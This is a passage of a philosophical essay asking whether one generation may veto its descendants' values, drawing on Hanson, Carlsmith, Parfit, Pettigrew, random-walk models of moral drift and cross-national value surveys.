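Williams draws a similar lesson about keeping options open. In 1861 the US Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked later amendments on the subject. The states did not ratify it. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed the amendment, since they might have been wrong. The same reasoning counts against trying to fix our own values permanently, and against allowing a change that would stop later people from reconsidering.

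The induction also counts against our descendants' judgment. Hanson advises readers who are tempted to fight the em future to first see it as its typical residents would, including what they enjoy and what they criticise about us. That is a sensible way to learn what their lives would be like, but if each generation is a poor judge of values, the residents' approval of their own values is not worth much more than our disapproval. They would be like the Romans, who were pleased to have given up human sacrifice, and their own successors may condemn them. One could avoid this problem by supposing that the later generation is always right, but then no generation could trust its verdict until the next one had confirmed it.

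### When we expect our descendants to condemn us

People also use future judgement as a reason to worry about what we do now. In a 2010 Washington Post article, *What Will Future Generations Condemn Us For?*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah suggested three signs that later generations will condemn a practice. First, people have already heard the arguments against it, as they had with slavery for centuries. Second, its defenders tend not to offer a moral case for it, and appeal instead to tradition, human nature or necessity. Third, its supporters avoid learning things that would trouble them, just as people wore slave-grown cotton without thinking about where it came from. Appiah names prisons, industrial meat production, the isolation of old people and damage to the environment as likely candidates.

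Appiah warns that it can be hard to tell at the time whether a movement is more like abolition or Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol that began in 1920. His signs don't always help. All three were present in 1900: everyone had heard the case against drink, drinkers appealed to custom and human nature, and many preferred not to think about what drunken husbands did to their families. Yet later Americans repealed the ban and mostly went on drinking. The signs seem more useful for finding practices whose defenders haven't thought hard enough, which would be worth knowing even if nobody in the future condemned us.

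The economist Bryan Caplan, in a 2013 post for Econlib, expects any future condemnation to be for "evil in plain sight", which anyone could have recognised at the time. He suggests three candidates, each drawn from a different political outlook: our treatment of animals (liberal), fetuses (conservative) and foreigners (libertarian). Even if we were certain that our descendants would condemn us, he writes, we might be right and they might be wrong. He still values the exercise because it weakens conformity. Slaveholders were comfortable partly because their neighbours were, and Caplan believes they would have been ready for honest argument if they had known how unpopular slavery would become.

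A commenter on the post doubted this, pointing out that white Southerners knew opinion elsewhere was turning against slavery, and they became more defensive and more racist. Condemnation from strangers in another country or century may simply be easy to dismiss. In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, readers of the writer Holden Karnofsky asked why they should care how future generations look back on them.

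The comments under Caplan's post also show how readily people assume that the future will share their views. One person expected posterity to condemn us for neglecting climate change, and another expected it to be dumbfounded that we had made it poorer to prevent a little warming. Others named the war on drugs, patents or compulsory schooling. One commenter saw the problem and said the exercise works only if you pick things you don't now think are wrong. This mirrors Alexander's complaint, since people who look forward to their descendants' approval and people who fear their condemnation both tend to imagine descendants who agree with them.

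How much a forecast should influence us also depends on how definite it is. In *The Normative Significance of Future Moral Revolutions*, Danaher and Hopster (2022) set out eight ways of responding to the prospect of such revolutions, without endorsing any of them, and find that the right response varies with how certain we are about what is coming. Knowing only that some of our values will one day look terrible doesn't tell us which to change, but if we can name the practice that will be condemned, we can examine the case against it now.

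We would also need to know why our descendants will condemn it. *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers* argues that an individual's later self is a better judge of moral questions when it has done the relevant thinking and learning. Another of Caplan's commenters guessed that people will be horrified by our treatment of farm animals once they have tasty substitutes for meat. In that case they would have no new arguments, and would only find it easier to act on the ones we already have. That might still make them better judges than we are, because they could condemn the practice without having to give up food they enjoy.

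## Is it inconsistent to reject our ancestors' veto and claim one over our descendants?

The consistency version of the argument applies even if the farmer of 1700 judged us correctly by his values and we judge our descendants correctly by ours. Whether it succeeds depends on what we mean when we claim a veto.

### From condemning to preventing

A woman who expects her descendants to stop caring about privacy can condemn that future, meaning that she judges it bad. She can wish that it won't happen. She can act to prevent it, perhaps by teaching her children to value privacy or by doing something more drastic. Or she can claim a right to prevent it, so that anyone who obstructed her would be doing wrong.

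She can reject the farmer's condemnation of her and still condemn the future without contradicting herself, because rejecting someone else's judgement doesn't require giving up her own. Her wishes are consistent too. She can want a future with privacy and be glad that the farmer didn't get the devout England he wanted, even though her descendants may be glad if she doesn't get her wish either.

Whether she can consistently try to prevent her descendants' values depends on why she thinks the farmer should not have prevented ours. If she thinks his values were worse than hers, she can act, but she then has to show that hers are better, which returns to the track-record version of the argument. If she thinks no generation may settle the values of a later one, she may not do so either. She may also think that the farmer was entitled to fight our values, and had good reason to, yet be relieved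 that he lost, just as a goalkeeper can believe that the striker ought to aim for the corner of the net and still hope that he misses. In that case, she can consistently fight her descendants' values too.

A right is much harder to defend. If every generation had a right to prevent later values that it condemned, the farmer's generation had one too, and the freethinkers who weakened his church violated it. Hardly anyone who enjoys the freedom to disbelieve will accept that.

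*Longtermism and the Ethics of Intergenerational Meddling* imagines that people in the nineteenth century could have made their gender roles, colonial hierarchies and attitudes to animals permanent, and asks why we should assume that we are wiser than they were. This is the track-record version again. Another of its examples doesn't depend on anyone's wisdom. Our descendants might think the best life is one spent plugged into a pod, in a simulated world with an AI for a partner. They would see a life without hunger, loneliness or disease where we would see a prison. The essay recommends that we behave like gardeners, who tend the soil without knowing exactly what will bloom, rather than architects, who fix the structure.

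Keeping the future open still requires deciding which choices to prevent. If people in 2100 wanted to make their own values permanent for everyone after them, we would have to overrule them to protect the next generation's choices. A rule against deciding later generations' values for them can allow this without contradiction, much as a law that protects freedom can forbid people from selling themselves into slavery.

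### What natural selection favours

When Hanson told Grace that controlling our descendants' values would be unfair, he left open why we should care so much about beings very unlike us. His fullest answer, in the Quillette essay, is that genetic and cultural evolution gave people a deep fear of strange and powerful rivals. Hanson thinks this fear makes sense when the rivals exist alongside us, but he argues that AIs with human-level abilities will be our descendants. Natural selection favours instincts for helping one's descendants, even very different ones, over putting one's own generation first, so in his view fighting them for being strange is an evolutionary mistake.

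Hanson counts AIs as our descendants by defining a person's genes as whatever in her encodes her behaviour and that of her descendants. In his view, most such human genes have been in culture, not DNA, for at least ten thousand years. People now train AIs to express and value things like laughter, friendship, law and democracy, and those AIs will tend to pass them on to the AIs they help to build. Hanson compares people who fear AI to someone who would let nobody leave Earth, in case the inhabitants of space one day became dominant. He says that until somebody lives in space, there are no rivals there to be hostile to, and it is only a place where some of our descendants might live.

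For Hanson, AI is only one case of this. In *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion*, he told two writers on AI risk that their concerns depended little on how artificial our descendants would be. In 2025 he complained in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* that arguments for AI doom prove too much, because they apply to any descendants changed by training or natural selection.

Even if Hanson is right about what selection favours, it doesn't follow that we should favour it. A man could leave more descendants by donating to every sperm bank that would accept him, but few men think they are making a mistake by not doing so. Hanson seems aware of this problem. In Lantz's account, he says that it is hard to know what we want, and that a theory predicting we will want something might be some reason to endorse wanting it. He calls a group a "fertile faction" if favouring it helps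 to spread one's genes or ideas. One's own generation is not a fertile faction, so he concludes that maybe we should favour it less. But he also lists race as a fertile faction, along with family and region, so his test would give some support to racial partiality, which many people regard as one of their ancestors' clearest errors.

The essay is more persuasive about fear. If our fear of strangers evolved to deal with living rivals, we have some reason to distrust it when we think about people who don't exist yet. But the woman who condemns a future without privacy thinks people would be worse off in it, and she may not be afraid of anyone.

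On Memetics' *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) also disputes the claim about descent, and Mowshowitz objects that AIs will never have our genes. Hanson replies that they could inherit our ideas, including our choice between democracy and autocracy, but counting ideas as genes causes him a problem. A bird's descendants can evolve a quite different beak and still carry most of its DNA, so a bird that helps very different descendants can still spread its genes. But if a person's values are among her genes, descendants who have dropped those values no longer carry those genes. If each generation kept 90% of the values it inherited, the tenth would have 0.9^10, or about 35%, of the original values, and the fiftieth about half of one per cent. On Hanson's definition, then, someone who wanted to spread her genes would have a reason to resist changes in values. He can answer that cultures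 that refuse to change lose out to cultures that allow it, but the more a culture changes in order to win, the less of the original culture survives.

A reply published with *2012 Robin Hanson comment on intelligence explosion evidence* points out that calling a computer virus or a nuclear weapon design our "child" would not tell us how to treat it. We would need to know whether it resembled a child in the ways that matter. Even if something were undoubtedly our descendant, that would not be enough for Hanson's argument. A mother whose son joins a violent gang may still love him while hoping that the police break up the gang.

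### Defending values we admit are provincial

In his *Book Review*, Alexander imagines a person who defends her values while admitting they are provincial. She can accept the parallel with our ancestors and still resist the future. In her view, the farmer was right to resist us given his values, just as we are right to resist our descendants given ours. Hanson concedes something similar in a passage Alexander quotes, saying that readers who reject the em future may be correct that doing so keeps them true to their core values.

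Someone who takes this position can't say that the farmer did wrong by trying to stop us, only that she is glad he failed. She also can't expect her descendants to obey her, since they will be right by their own values to ignore her. A slaveholder in 1860 could also have defended slavery in the same words.

She may also find that fairness is one of her provincial values. Many people now believe that others should be free to live as they choose, even if they choose badly. If she believes this, she can't answer the charge of inconsistency by saying that she is only defending her own values, because two of those values conflict. The farmer, who thought that God had arranged the ranks of society, would have felt much less conflict.

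Mowshowitz defends partiality more openly. Hanson complains that people demand far more conformity from AIs than from their grandchildren. Mowshowitz agrees that he demands more from AIs, and says it would be worse to be indifferent to how the universe turns out. Hanson says he wouldn't much mind if AIs eventually went their own way, as a person might not mind her grandchildren using an inheritance against her instructions. Mowshowitz answers that a grandparent whose heir squanders a fortune might just be sad, or might wish the heir had never been born. He asks how bad the AIs' future would have to be before Hanson wished nobody had built them.

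Hanson would reject a future only if it were worse than humanity living for some further number of years and then going extinct. He finds such judgements very hard, but says that a vast, uniform future with no complexity would disappoint him. Mowshowitz would be mostly content with a civilisation that filled the galaxy and had the values of China in 2000 BC. Both men would accept descendants very different from us, but both would reject some futures. They disagree about which futures to reject and how likely AIs are to bring them about.

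### If the future would be worthless

Consistency requires us to treat the two vetoes alike, but we could do that by granting both. Carlsmith uses this point in answering Hanson. In Carlsmith's reconstruction, Hanson says people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone, or to have values that would make the future nearly worthless. Hanson argues that AIs will resemble us more than these people expect and future humans will resemble us less, so the extra fear is an arbitrary preference for one's own group.

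Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that people will train AIs to fit into the human economy to the conclusion that AIs will share our values. But he is willing to suppose that Hanson is right about future humans, and that human values, left alone, would change until our descendants built a world as worthless from our point of view as one an AI had turned into paperclips. In that case, he argues, we should try to control the future more if we care whether it has value. Hanson's parallel would give us a reason to worry about our human descendants as well as AIs, and no reason to stop worrying about either.

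Carlsmith thinks this kind of control doesn't require us to fix our present opinions for ever, because we can leave room for changes we would endorse on reflection. He also denies that it amounts to brainwashing. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips, and somebody diverts it towards a button that will create Bill, who cares about moral duty. Nobody has brainwashed Sally, because she never exists. The reply about computer viruses is similar. If choosing to build friendly minds counts as brainwashing, so does choosing to build unfriendly ones.

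This weakens Hanson's complaint about fairness, because it is hard to be unfair to somebody who never exists. But the boulder example works because the choice of button determines who comes into being. A government that preserved today's values by banning books and jailing dissenters would be coercing people who do exist, and they could fairly complain. Ordinary upbringing falls in between. Hanson says that we raise children to be like us while letting them choose some things for themselves. So whether a generation wrongs anyone in trying to pass on its values can depend greatly on how it does so.

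Carlsmith still feels uneasy about controlling future people's values, and in a companion essay, *An even deeper atheism*, he explains why we should feel more uneasy. He examines the view, which he associates with the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, that value is fragile. On this view, a very powerful agent with goals only slightly different from ours would leave almost nothing we care about. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a future whose inhabitants never get bored, and so replay a single perfect experience for ever. But Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with that kind of future. If it would destroy all value, then by Yudkowsky's standard his friends are no better than an AI that wants paperclips.

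The same could happen between people who agree about nearly everything. Classical utilitarians want to maximise happiness and reduce suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. In ordinary life they approve of most of the same things, but with unlimited power one would fill the universe with bliss and the other might leave it empty. The suspicion can even extend to one's own future self. A person might read a book or fall in love, and her values might change just enough that she no longer meets the standard she set the week before.

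Carlsmith doesn't accept this extreme distrust or attribute it to Yudkowsky. He thinks a great many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. If we condemned every descendant whose values differ from ours, we would also have to condemn most people now alive, and they could condemn us by the same standard. One commenter on the essay adds that if every powerful newcomer with different values made things worse for us, ordinary population growth would be bad too. The commenter doubts he would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion.

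We manage to live alongside people whose values differ from ours partly because none of them has complete power. Carlsmith therefore suggests thinking less about whether others share our values and more about the balance of power. He doesn't think this is enough, because a world divided among AIs that each wanted a different kind of office supply would have no dictator but still not be worth much. The idea is also difficult to extend across generations. People alive at the same time can check each other's power, but people in 2300 can't check our power over them, so they would have to rely on limits we had placed on ourselves.

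### The Russian nobleman

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar conflict within a single life in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. A young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia expects to inherit vast estates. As a socialist, he plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only his corrupted later self. Years later, he has lost his ideals and asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she should refuse. The person who receives a promise can usually release the one who made it, but Parfit thinks the older man isn't, in the relevant sense, the person she made the promise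 to.

If Parfit is right, people may sometimes veto values they will later hold. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that Parfit also believes nobody can bind someone else by a promise. If the older man is the same person as the younger, he can release his wife from her promise. If he is too different to release her, the younger man had no right to sign away the older man's inheritance. Beck adds that the wife may have changed as much as her husband over the roughly twenty years that have passed, so her promise may no longer bind her.

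The appeal of the young man's cause also matters. Suppose he were a reactionary who feared that age would make him generous, and he made his wife promise never to let him give the peasants any land. If he later begged her to let him, most people would probably want her to break the promise. So our sympathy in Parfit's version may come from our views about land and peasants rather than from a belief that earlier selves have authority over later ones. The young man also doesn't try to stop his values from changing. He only restricts what he can do after they change, as a generation might let its descendants stop caring about privacy while protecting those who still want it.

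The philosopher Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes giving each self a weight instead of a veto. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves. To assess an option, she multiplies the value that each self would place on it by the weight of that self, and adds up the results:

V = w(past) × U(past) + w(present) × U(present) + w(future) × U(future)

Each U is the value the corresponding self places on the option, and the weights add up to 1. Pettigrew lets a self count for more if it shares more memories and beliefs with the present self, which usually means it is closer in time. It also counts for more if its values are closer to present ones, or if it made sacrifices that benefit the present self.

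One of Pettigrew's characters, Fernando, can irrevocably commit to giving a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do it, but knows that once he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Suppose that his past and present selves both value the commitment at 10 and refusing it at 6, while his future self will value them at 4 and 12. If all three selves have equal weight, each option scores 8. If the future self has a weight of 0.2 and the others have 0.4 each, committing scores 8.8 and refusing scores 7.2. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should commit, because his future self's values are so far from his present ones. On this theory, the future self can't change the outcome just by caring more intensely about the money, since his values would then be even further from Fernando's present ones and he would get less weight.

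The weights can also favour change. Another character, Aneri, can take a conservation job that she will always value at 6, or join the police, which she now values at 2 but would come to value at 18 because the work would change her. If her future self has weight w, the police job scores 2(1−w) + 18w, or 2 + 16w, which is more than 6 if w is greater than a quarter. A generation could reason in the same way about a future that it condemned and its descendants would love, and neither generation would have a veto. But if we give people less weight because their values are far from ours, we discount the descendants we disagree with, and anyone who thinks our veto is unfair will object to this too.

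Pettigrew also holds that someone who has justly benefited from certain kinds of sacrifice owes some weight to the preferences of whoever made them, whether that was another person or their own past self. In his example, a grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her granddaughter, and hoped that she would go to university. After the grandmother's death, it is reasonable for the granddaughter to let that hope tip a close decision. By the same principle, we may owe something to a farmer who drained fields that still feed us. We could, for instance, look after his churchyard without going to church. We can therefore reject his veto and still give his wishes some weight, and we can consistently ask our descendants to treat our wishes the same way.

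Pettigrew's theory also helps to explain why, as Carlsmith pointed out about the Greeks, our gladness that nobody prevented our values proves little. Suppose someone is indifferent between reading a bleak novel and a cheerful one, and will be glad to have read whichever he picks. After the bleak one, he would value having read it at 3 and having read the cheerful one at 1. After the cheerful one, he would value having read it at 9 and having read the bleak one at 5. He would be glad either way, but the comparison that matters is between 3 and 9. We can't make that comparison for our own values, because we don't know how people would have felt about the values they would otherwise have had.

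### The power to enforce a veto

The farmer could do little to stop a future he condemned, though people of his time did try to control what came after them. English landowners, for example, used family settlements to decide who would own their estates for generations to come. In a 1682 case, the courts began to develop the rule against perpetuities, which traditionally limits such control to the lifetime of someone already living plus 21 years. The rule takes away some of landowners' power over their heirs, but it also frees them from some of their own ancestors' control.

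Values were much harder to control than land. Hanson tells Mowshowitz that in the past nobody ran the world, and places that refused to change lost out to places that allowed it. He thinks controlling the direction of change now would require some form of global government, which he considers enormously dangerous. He also doubts anyone will ever be able to fix the values of AIs indefinitely, and thinks that once colonists leave for other stars, it will be too late for a whole civilisation to decide together which changes to allow. *Longtermism and the Ethics of Intergenerational Meddling* takes more seriously the possibility that early political or technological decisions could entrench values for thousands of years.

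If that is possible, the difference in power strengthens the consistency version. We can easily grant that the farmer was entitled to try to stop us, because he was almost certain to fail. But if we say the same of a generation that would probably succeed, we give it a veto. Not every generation could have one. If people in 1700 had fixed their values for ever, nobody afterwards would have had different values to defend. Only the first generation with enough power could make full use of a veto, so a person who claims it for her own generation can't be relying on a right that all generations share. She has to explain what makes her generation special, beyond being the first with the power.

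A narrower veto would avoid this problem. Each generation could forbid its successors to end all later choice, for example by letting humanity die out, and the next generation could still forbid the same thing. But each generation would be tempted to add whatever else it found unbearable. The farmer would probably have added unbelief, since he thought unbelievers lost their souls.

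## Have values improved, or does the past only look worse from here?

Both the track-record version of the argument and the main objection to it assume that past changes in values were mostly improvements. According to the random-walk hypothesis, however, values drift without any overall direction, and past values seem to have moved toward ours only because ours are the most recent.

### How drift can look like progress

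A commenter on Karnofsky's post about moral progress used a graph by Nico Mace to illustrate how aimless change can look like progress. The graph shows several random walks through a high-dimensional space, plotting each walk's distance from the point it reaches at step 10,000. That distance has to fall to zero by the last step, so each walk seems to have been heading for its end point all along.

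The effect is easy to derive. Suppose a society has d values, and in each generation every value takes a random step with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. The steps are independent of one another. After n generations, a single value has changed by the sum of n steps, x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Squaring this sum gives n terms such as x₁², which average s² each, and cross terms such as 2x₁x₂, which average zero because the steps are independent. The expected squared change in one value is therefore s²·n. If D is the distance between the society's values at the two dates, Pythagoras's theorem lets us add up the squared changes in all d values:

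E[D²] = d·s²·n

The formula depends only on how many generations separate the two dates, so it gives the same answer looking back as looking forward. In Schwitzgebel's toy model there are 26 values. If s is 0.05, the expected squared distance grows by 26 × 0.0025, or 0.065, per generation. Its square root (the root-mean-square distance) gives a typical distance from the present:

| Generations from now | −40 | −20 | −10 | 0 | +10 | +20 | +40 |
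|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical distance | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

If a generation is 25 years, the table covers a thousand years in each direction. Someone who disapproves of other societies in proportion to their distance from her own will see past improvement in the left half and future decline in the right half, even though values in the model get neither better nor worse. The farmer of 1700, who is 13 generations back at a typical distance of 0.9, would see as much decline between his time and ours as we see improvement.

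The formula ignores the limits of Schwitzgebel's scale, which runs from −1 to +1. Those limits would eventually make the typical distance level off at about 4.2, but at this pace that would take many hundreds of generations.

The model is also consistent with some people believing that morals are getting worse. If they judge by the standards of their childhood, as Alexander suggests, the oldest of them are using standards from two or three generations ago, and society has been moving away from those standards ever since.

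The commenter thinks values change with some "rhyme and reason" rather than at random, but sees no good reason so far to think that this process favours better values so reliably that we should defer to later societies. The commenter aims the graph at people who treat the appearance of progress as evidence of that reliability.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had raised the same problem in *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008), a blog post that follows up a dialogue between two invented characters, Obert and Subhan. Obert points to the end of slavery and the spread of democracy as moral progress. Subhan answers that if you measure progress only by the difference from your current state, a random walk will seem to progress too. Yudkowsky compares this to charting the difference between past and present, seeing it shrink steadily, and predicting that it will keep shrinking in the future, even though it has already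 reached zero at the present.

One might reply that we don't measure the past against ourselves, because we can imagine people who are morally better than us. Yudkowsky, for example, is unsure of the moral status of chimpanzees, so he can easily imagine a later civilisation that counts them as people and blames us for how we treated them. But he concedes that this doesn't prove that progress has occurred.

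The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a woman's ideal lies at a distance e from present values, in a direction unrelated to past steps. The expected squared distance between her ideal and the values of n generations ago is e² + d·s²·n. If e is 0.5, the society of ten generations ago typically lies 0.95 from her ideal, nearly twice as far as her own society, even though values have only drifted. If e is 3, the older society typically lies 3.1 from her ideal and her own lies 3. The illusion is therefore slight only for someone who thinks her own society is very far from what it should be.

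Yudkowsky therefore asks for evidence that moral change has a direction, beyond a list of changes we like. He also asks how people acquire a moral ideal they lacked before. If progress simply meant more democracy, for instance, we would still need to know how people who had no notion of democracy as a good thing came to invent it.

### Looking for a direction

One reader of Yudkowsky's post proposes a test that traces moral judgements that have changed as far back as possible and counts how often each has flipped. A random walk should produce more flips than a process with a direction, even a noisy one. But drifting values may flip too rarely for the count to be much use. In the example above, a value that starts at +0.4 has only about a one-in-six chance of falling below zero at any time in the next 40 generations. After a thousand years of such drift, a historian would find most of these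 values still on the side where they began, and might wrongly conclude that something was holding them there.

Schwitzgebel suggests studying the whole path that a society's values take. If +0.8 is the morally correct setting for some value, societies near +0.8 should stay there or soon return. He calls such a setting magnetic. A society that starts at −0.6 should work its way up, with some relapses, perhaps through −0.4, −0.1 and −0.2 to +0.2. If values move at random, no setting should be hard to leave, and trends should be temporary and run in both directions. To find out which pattern holds, he would survey many cultures over centuries or, better, millennia, checking, for example, whether norms of sexual purity ebb and flow and whether societies that have rejected the worst kinds of racism slide back. He admits that this would be difficult to do well.

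Some familiar trends look less steady over a long period. One commenter on Karnofsky's post points out that acceptance of homosexuality has not grown steadily since the ancient Greeks. Another observes that intolerance of cousin marriage has grown over the past century or so. This may be a counterexample to the philosopher Michael Huemer's remark, quoted by Hanson, that it is difficult to think of any issue on which attitudes have become less liberal. But the commenter attributes the trend in the United States to beliefs about genetic risk, so people there may have changed their beliefs about the facts rather than their values.

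Even a long, unbroken trend may be random. A reader of Schwitzgebel's post describes a random walk with momentum, in which a value tends to keep moving in the same direction. Suppose that each value moves by 0.05 every generation and keeps its previous direction nine times out of ten. The chance that it moves the same way for ten generations in a row is 0.9⁹, or 39%, so about ten of the 26 values would have moved in one direction for the last 250 years. Without momentum, the chance is 0.5⁹, or 0.2%, and probably none of the values would have done so. The reader thinks the model with momentum is plausibly closer to how moral attitudes change than a moral arc or a plain random walk.

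Schwitzgebel replies that this is why he would rather compare cultures than follow a single one. Momentum can keep a culture moving, but it can't make two isolated cultures move the same way. Five isolated cultures would all drift in the same direction on a given value only one time in 16. He adds that if we knew how long momentum usually lasts, we could allow for it, as people try to do with share prices.

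But isolated cultures are hard to find. Countries influence one another through trade, conquest and film, so a trend in fifty countries could be a single random walk that they all share.

### What the surveys show

The best data on many countries cover only a few decades. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave to the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. For each of 40 questions, they measured how widely the countries' average answers were spread in each round of the survey. The spread grew on 27 questions.

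It grew most on questions that set personal freedom against obedience. Between the first round and the last, it rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% on euthanasia, and by 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in children. In the first surveys of the two countries, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as important. In the latest surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did.

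This divergence seems to count against a general movement towards moral truth, but cultures moving towards the same values can grow apart for a while if some change faster than others. Jackson and Medvedev compare Canada with Hong Kong, where average income followed a similar path between 2000 and 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average view of whether homosexuality is justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap between them grew by half. Cultures whose values changed independently and at random would diverge too, so we can't tell from divergence alone whether values have a direction.

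The direction in which each place moved is more informative. On the seven questions where countries diverged most, Europe, Oceania and the Americas moved steadily towards personal freedom, while average opinion in Asia and Africa stayed roughly the same. *Cultures and Persons* (2019), a review of research on cultural differences, reports that values favouring personal freedom rose in almost all the nations sampled, but most slowly in traditional economies. If countries drifted independently, we would expect about as many to move towards obedience as away from it. Pakistan moved towards obedience, but many more countries moved away from it.

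These 76 countries are not separate tests, though, because Jackson and Medvedev found that neighbouring countries have become more alike. On their standardised measure, the link between geographic closeness and similar values rose from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the last. Wealth was an even stronger predictor. The evidence of a shared direction may therefore come from a few regions that each moved as a group. The period is also less than two generations long, so momentum could explain all of the shared movement. The divergence has slowed as well. Among 33 countries with data for three successive decades, values became more distinctive between the 1990s and the 2000s, with no significant change after that.

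Comparing moral issues gives a different kind of evidence. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) used surveys from 94 societies to estimate which way opinion had moved on 33 issues, and examined the arguments for both sides of each. Opinion tended to move towards the side that people could better defend by appealing to harm, fairness or liberty, and this effect was stronger in societies that relied more on such arguments. A random walk might move opinion worldwide in one direction on a single issue, but there is no reason to expect it to favour the same kind of argument on many issues.

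Manners seem to be changing similarly. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) compares recent ratings of what is appropriate in everyday situations with ratings from 2000 to 2003, covering 22 societies in its main analysis. The researchers had predicted the change, assuming that people everywhere were coming to care more about liberty and less about purity.

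These studies make it hard to believe that values have changed independently and at random in recent decades. But if many values change together, agreement among 33 issues may be closer to one observation than to 33. As a society becomes more individualistic, its members will probably change their views on divorce, obedience and euthanasia together, and these values could still be drifting at random as a group.

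### Would a direction be evidence of progress?

Even if the trend is real and lasts for centuries, it could lead somewhere bad. The philosopher François Kammerer made this point to Schwitzgebel, who added it to his post. If capitalism is coming to dominate the world, history may follow an arc that isn't moral. Values would then be magnetic and trends would last, as Schwitzgebel's test requires, but values would be approaching the setting that suits capitalism.

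Hanson goes further in *Testing Moral Progress*, arguing that we shouldn't expect a steady trend from people who are learning moral truths. Suppose a rational person thinks there is a 50% chance that eating meat is wrong, and expects to put it at 70% after a year of reading. If she can foresee that, she already has grounds for 70%. Her best forecast of her future confidence must equal her present confidence, so her opinion should rise or fall unpredictably as evidence comes in. In Hanson's view, rational learning should produce a random walk, but lately we mostly see steady trends.

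If he is right, a random walk wouldn't rule out progress, but it would have to be a particular kind of walk. When someone starts with a probability p and updates rationally, the squares of all her later changes add up to at most p(1−p) on average. If she starts at 50%, the limit is 0.25, so her changes must eventually become small as the question is settled. Pure drift has no such limit, so one could look for changes in values that shrink over time, though a society that kept finding new evidence on new questions might not show this pattern.

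But Hanson's argument applies to ideal reasoners, which societies are not. Children begin with their parents' values, and people give up comfortable errors slowly. If each generation corrected a tenth of the error it inherited, values would move steadily towards the truth, and an outsider could predict the next step. A steady trend is therefore evidence against perfectly rational learning, but it is compatible with the slow learning that most believers in moral progress have in mind.

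Hanson also says that what we have seen is change, and it isn't obvious that opinions vary less now than thousands of years ago. Jackson and Medvedev's results support him for recent decades.

### Standards that don't assume present values

Whether a direction is good depends on a standard. In *The Shape of Things to Come* (2023), the philosopher Hanno Sauer takes moral progress to mean simply that things get morally better. People disagree about what makes them better, and he argues that no definition can settle this. In a 1977 paper he discusses, the philosopher Ruth Macklin says that one society is morally ahead of another if it is less tolerant of human suffering or better recognises people's dignity and autonomy. Sauer agrees that both are progress, but points out that someone who denied this would be making a moral claim, not misusing a word. The farmer might well deny it, since he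 could hate needless suffering and still rank piety above autonomy.

A standard that the farmer shared would be more convincing. Sauer reports that the philosopher Evans proposes using a population's welfare as a proxy for moral progress. The farmer would partly accept this, because he would be glad that nearly all our children survive. But he wouldn't accept it as the whole standard, because he would think a society could be healthy and comfortable while its members lost their souls.

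Another standard for progress is whether people live up better to values their ancestors already held. Sauer suspects that societies improve in this way more often than they discover new values. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post cites the psychologist Steven Pinker's figures on the long decline of violent death. Another argues that early societies also wanted to reduce violent crime, in which case the decline is an improvement by their standards as well as ours. A third reports the criticism that the figures would have supported the opposite conclusion if the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 had ended in nuclear war. Better behaviour also needn't come from better values. In *Moral Progress Is Not Like STEM Progress*, Hanson suggests that people may have become more moral because they are richer and safer, which makes it easier to act morally. We also can't use this standard to judge whether it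 was good to give up a value, as we did with honour.

Another of Yudkowsky's readers proposes checking whether people now have fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. This standard favours no particular value, so it can't be biased towards ours. But it doesn't determine which preference in a circle to reverse, and a society that enslaved every foreigner it could catch might be perfectly consistent.

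In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell doubt that any fixed list of correct values can serve as the standard, since people have so often been wrong about morality. They propose treating our standards as provisional and examining the conditions in which people form moral judgements. A judgement deserves more trust if the people making it know the relevant facts, including the results of following the norm. They should also know the alternatives and how norms have changed before, hear from everyone concerned, and guard against predictable biases.

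Inequality is one source of such bias. Buchanan and Powell retell a case from Alexis de Tocqueville's *Democracy in America*, in which a French noblewoman writes to her daughter before the Revolution. She comes across as a thoughtful, loving grandmother. Then she mentions that the authorities broke the leader of a tax protest in the local village on the wheel and hanged thirteen others, and she calls this a fine example. The victims were her neighbours, but her rank meant that she never had to deal with them as equals. Inequality can also produce misleading evidence that seems to justify it. If a society denies women all but the most basic education, few women will be able to show what they could have learned, and experience will seem to confirm that they are less capable.

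By this standard, we can rate a change without first deciding whether its result is good. Opponents of slavery could read Olaudah Equiano's and Frederick Douglass's accounts of their own enslavement, while its defenders often tried to suppress such testimony. People who had listened to slaves were in a better position to judge slavery than people who had not.

The farmer could object that this standard is not neutral either. Buchanan and Powell hold that people are best placed to judge human rights where those rights are already fairly well established, because only there can everyone show their abilities. He might reply that people are best placed to judge piety where everyone prays. I think their position is stronger than his, because he already accepts part of it. He would not trust a court that heard only one side of a dispute over his land, or a witness who stood to gain from the verdict.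 He would have to explain why those rules should not also apply to disputes about how to treat slaves or women. He could still defend his views on the worship of God by saying that he has heard the unbelievers and remains unconvinced.

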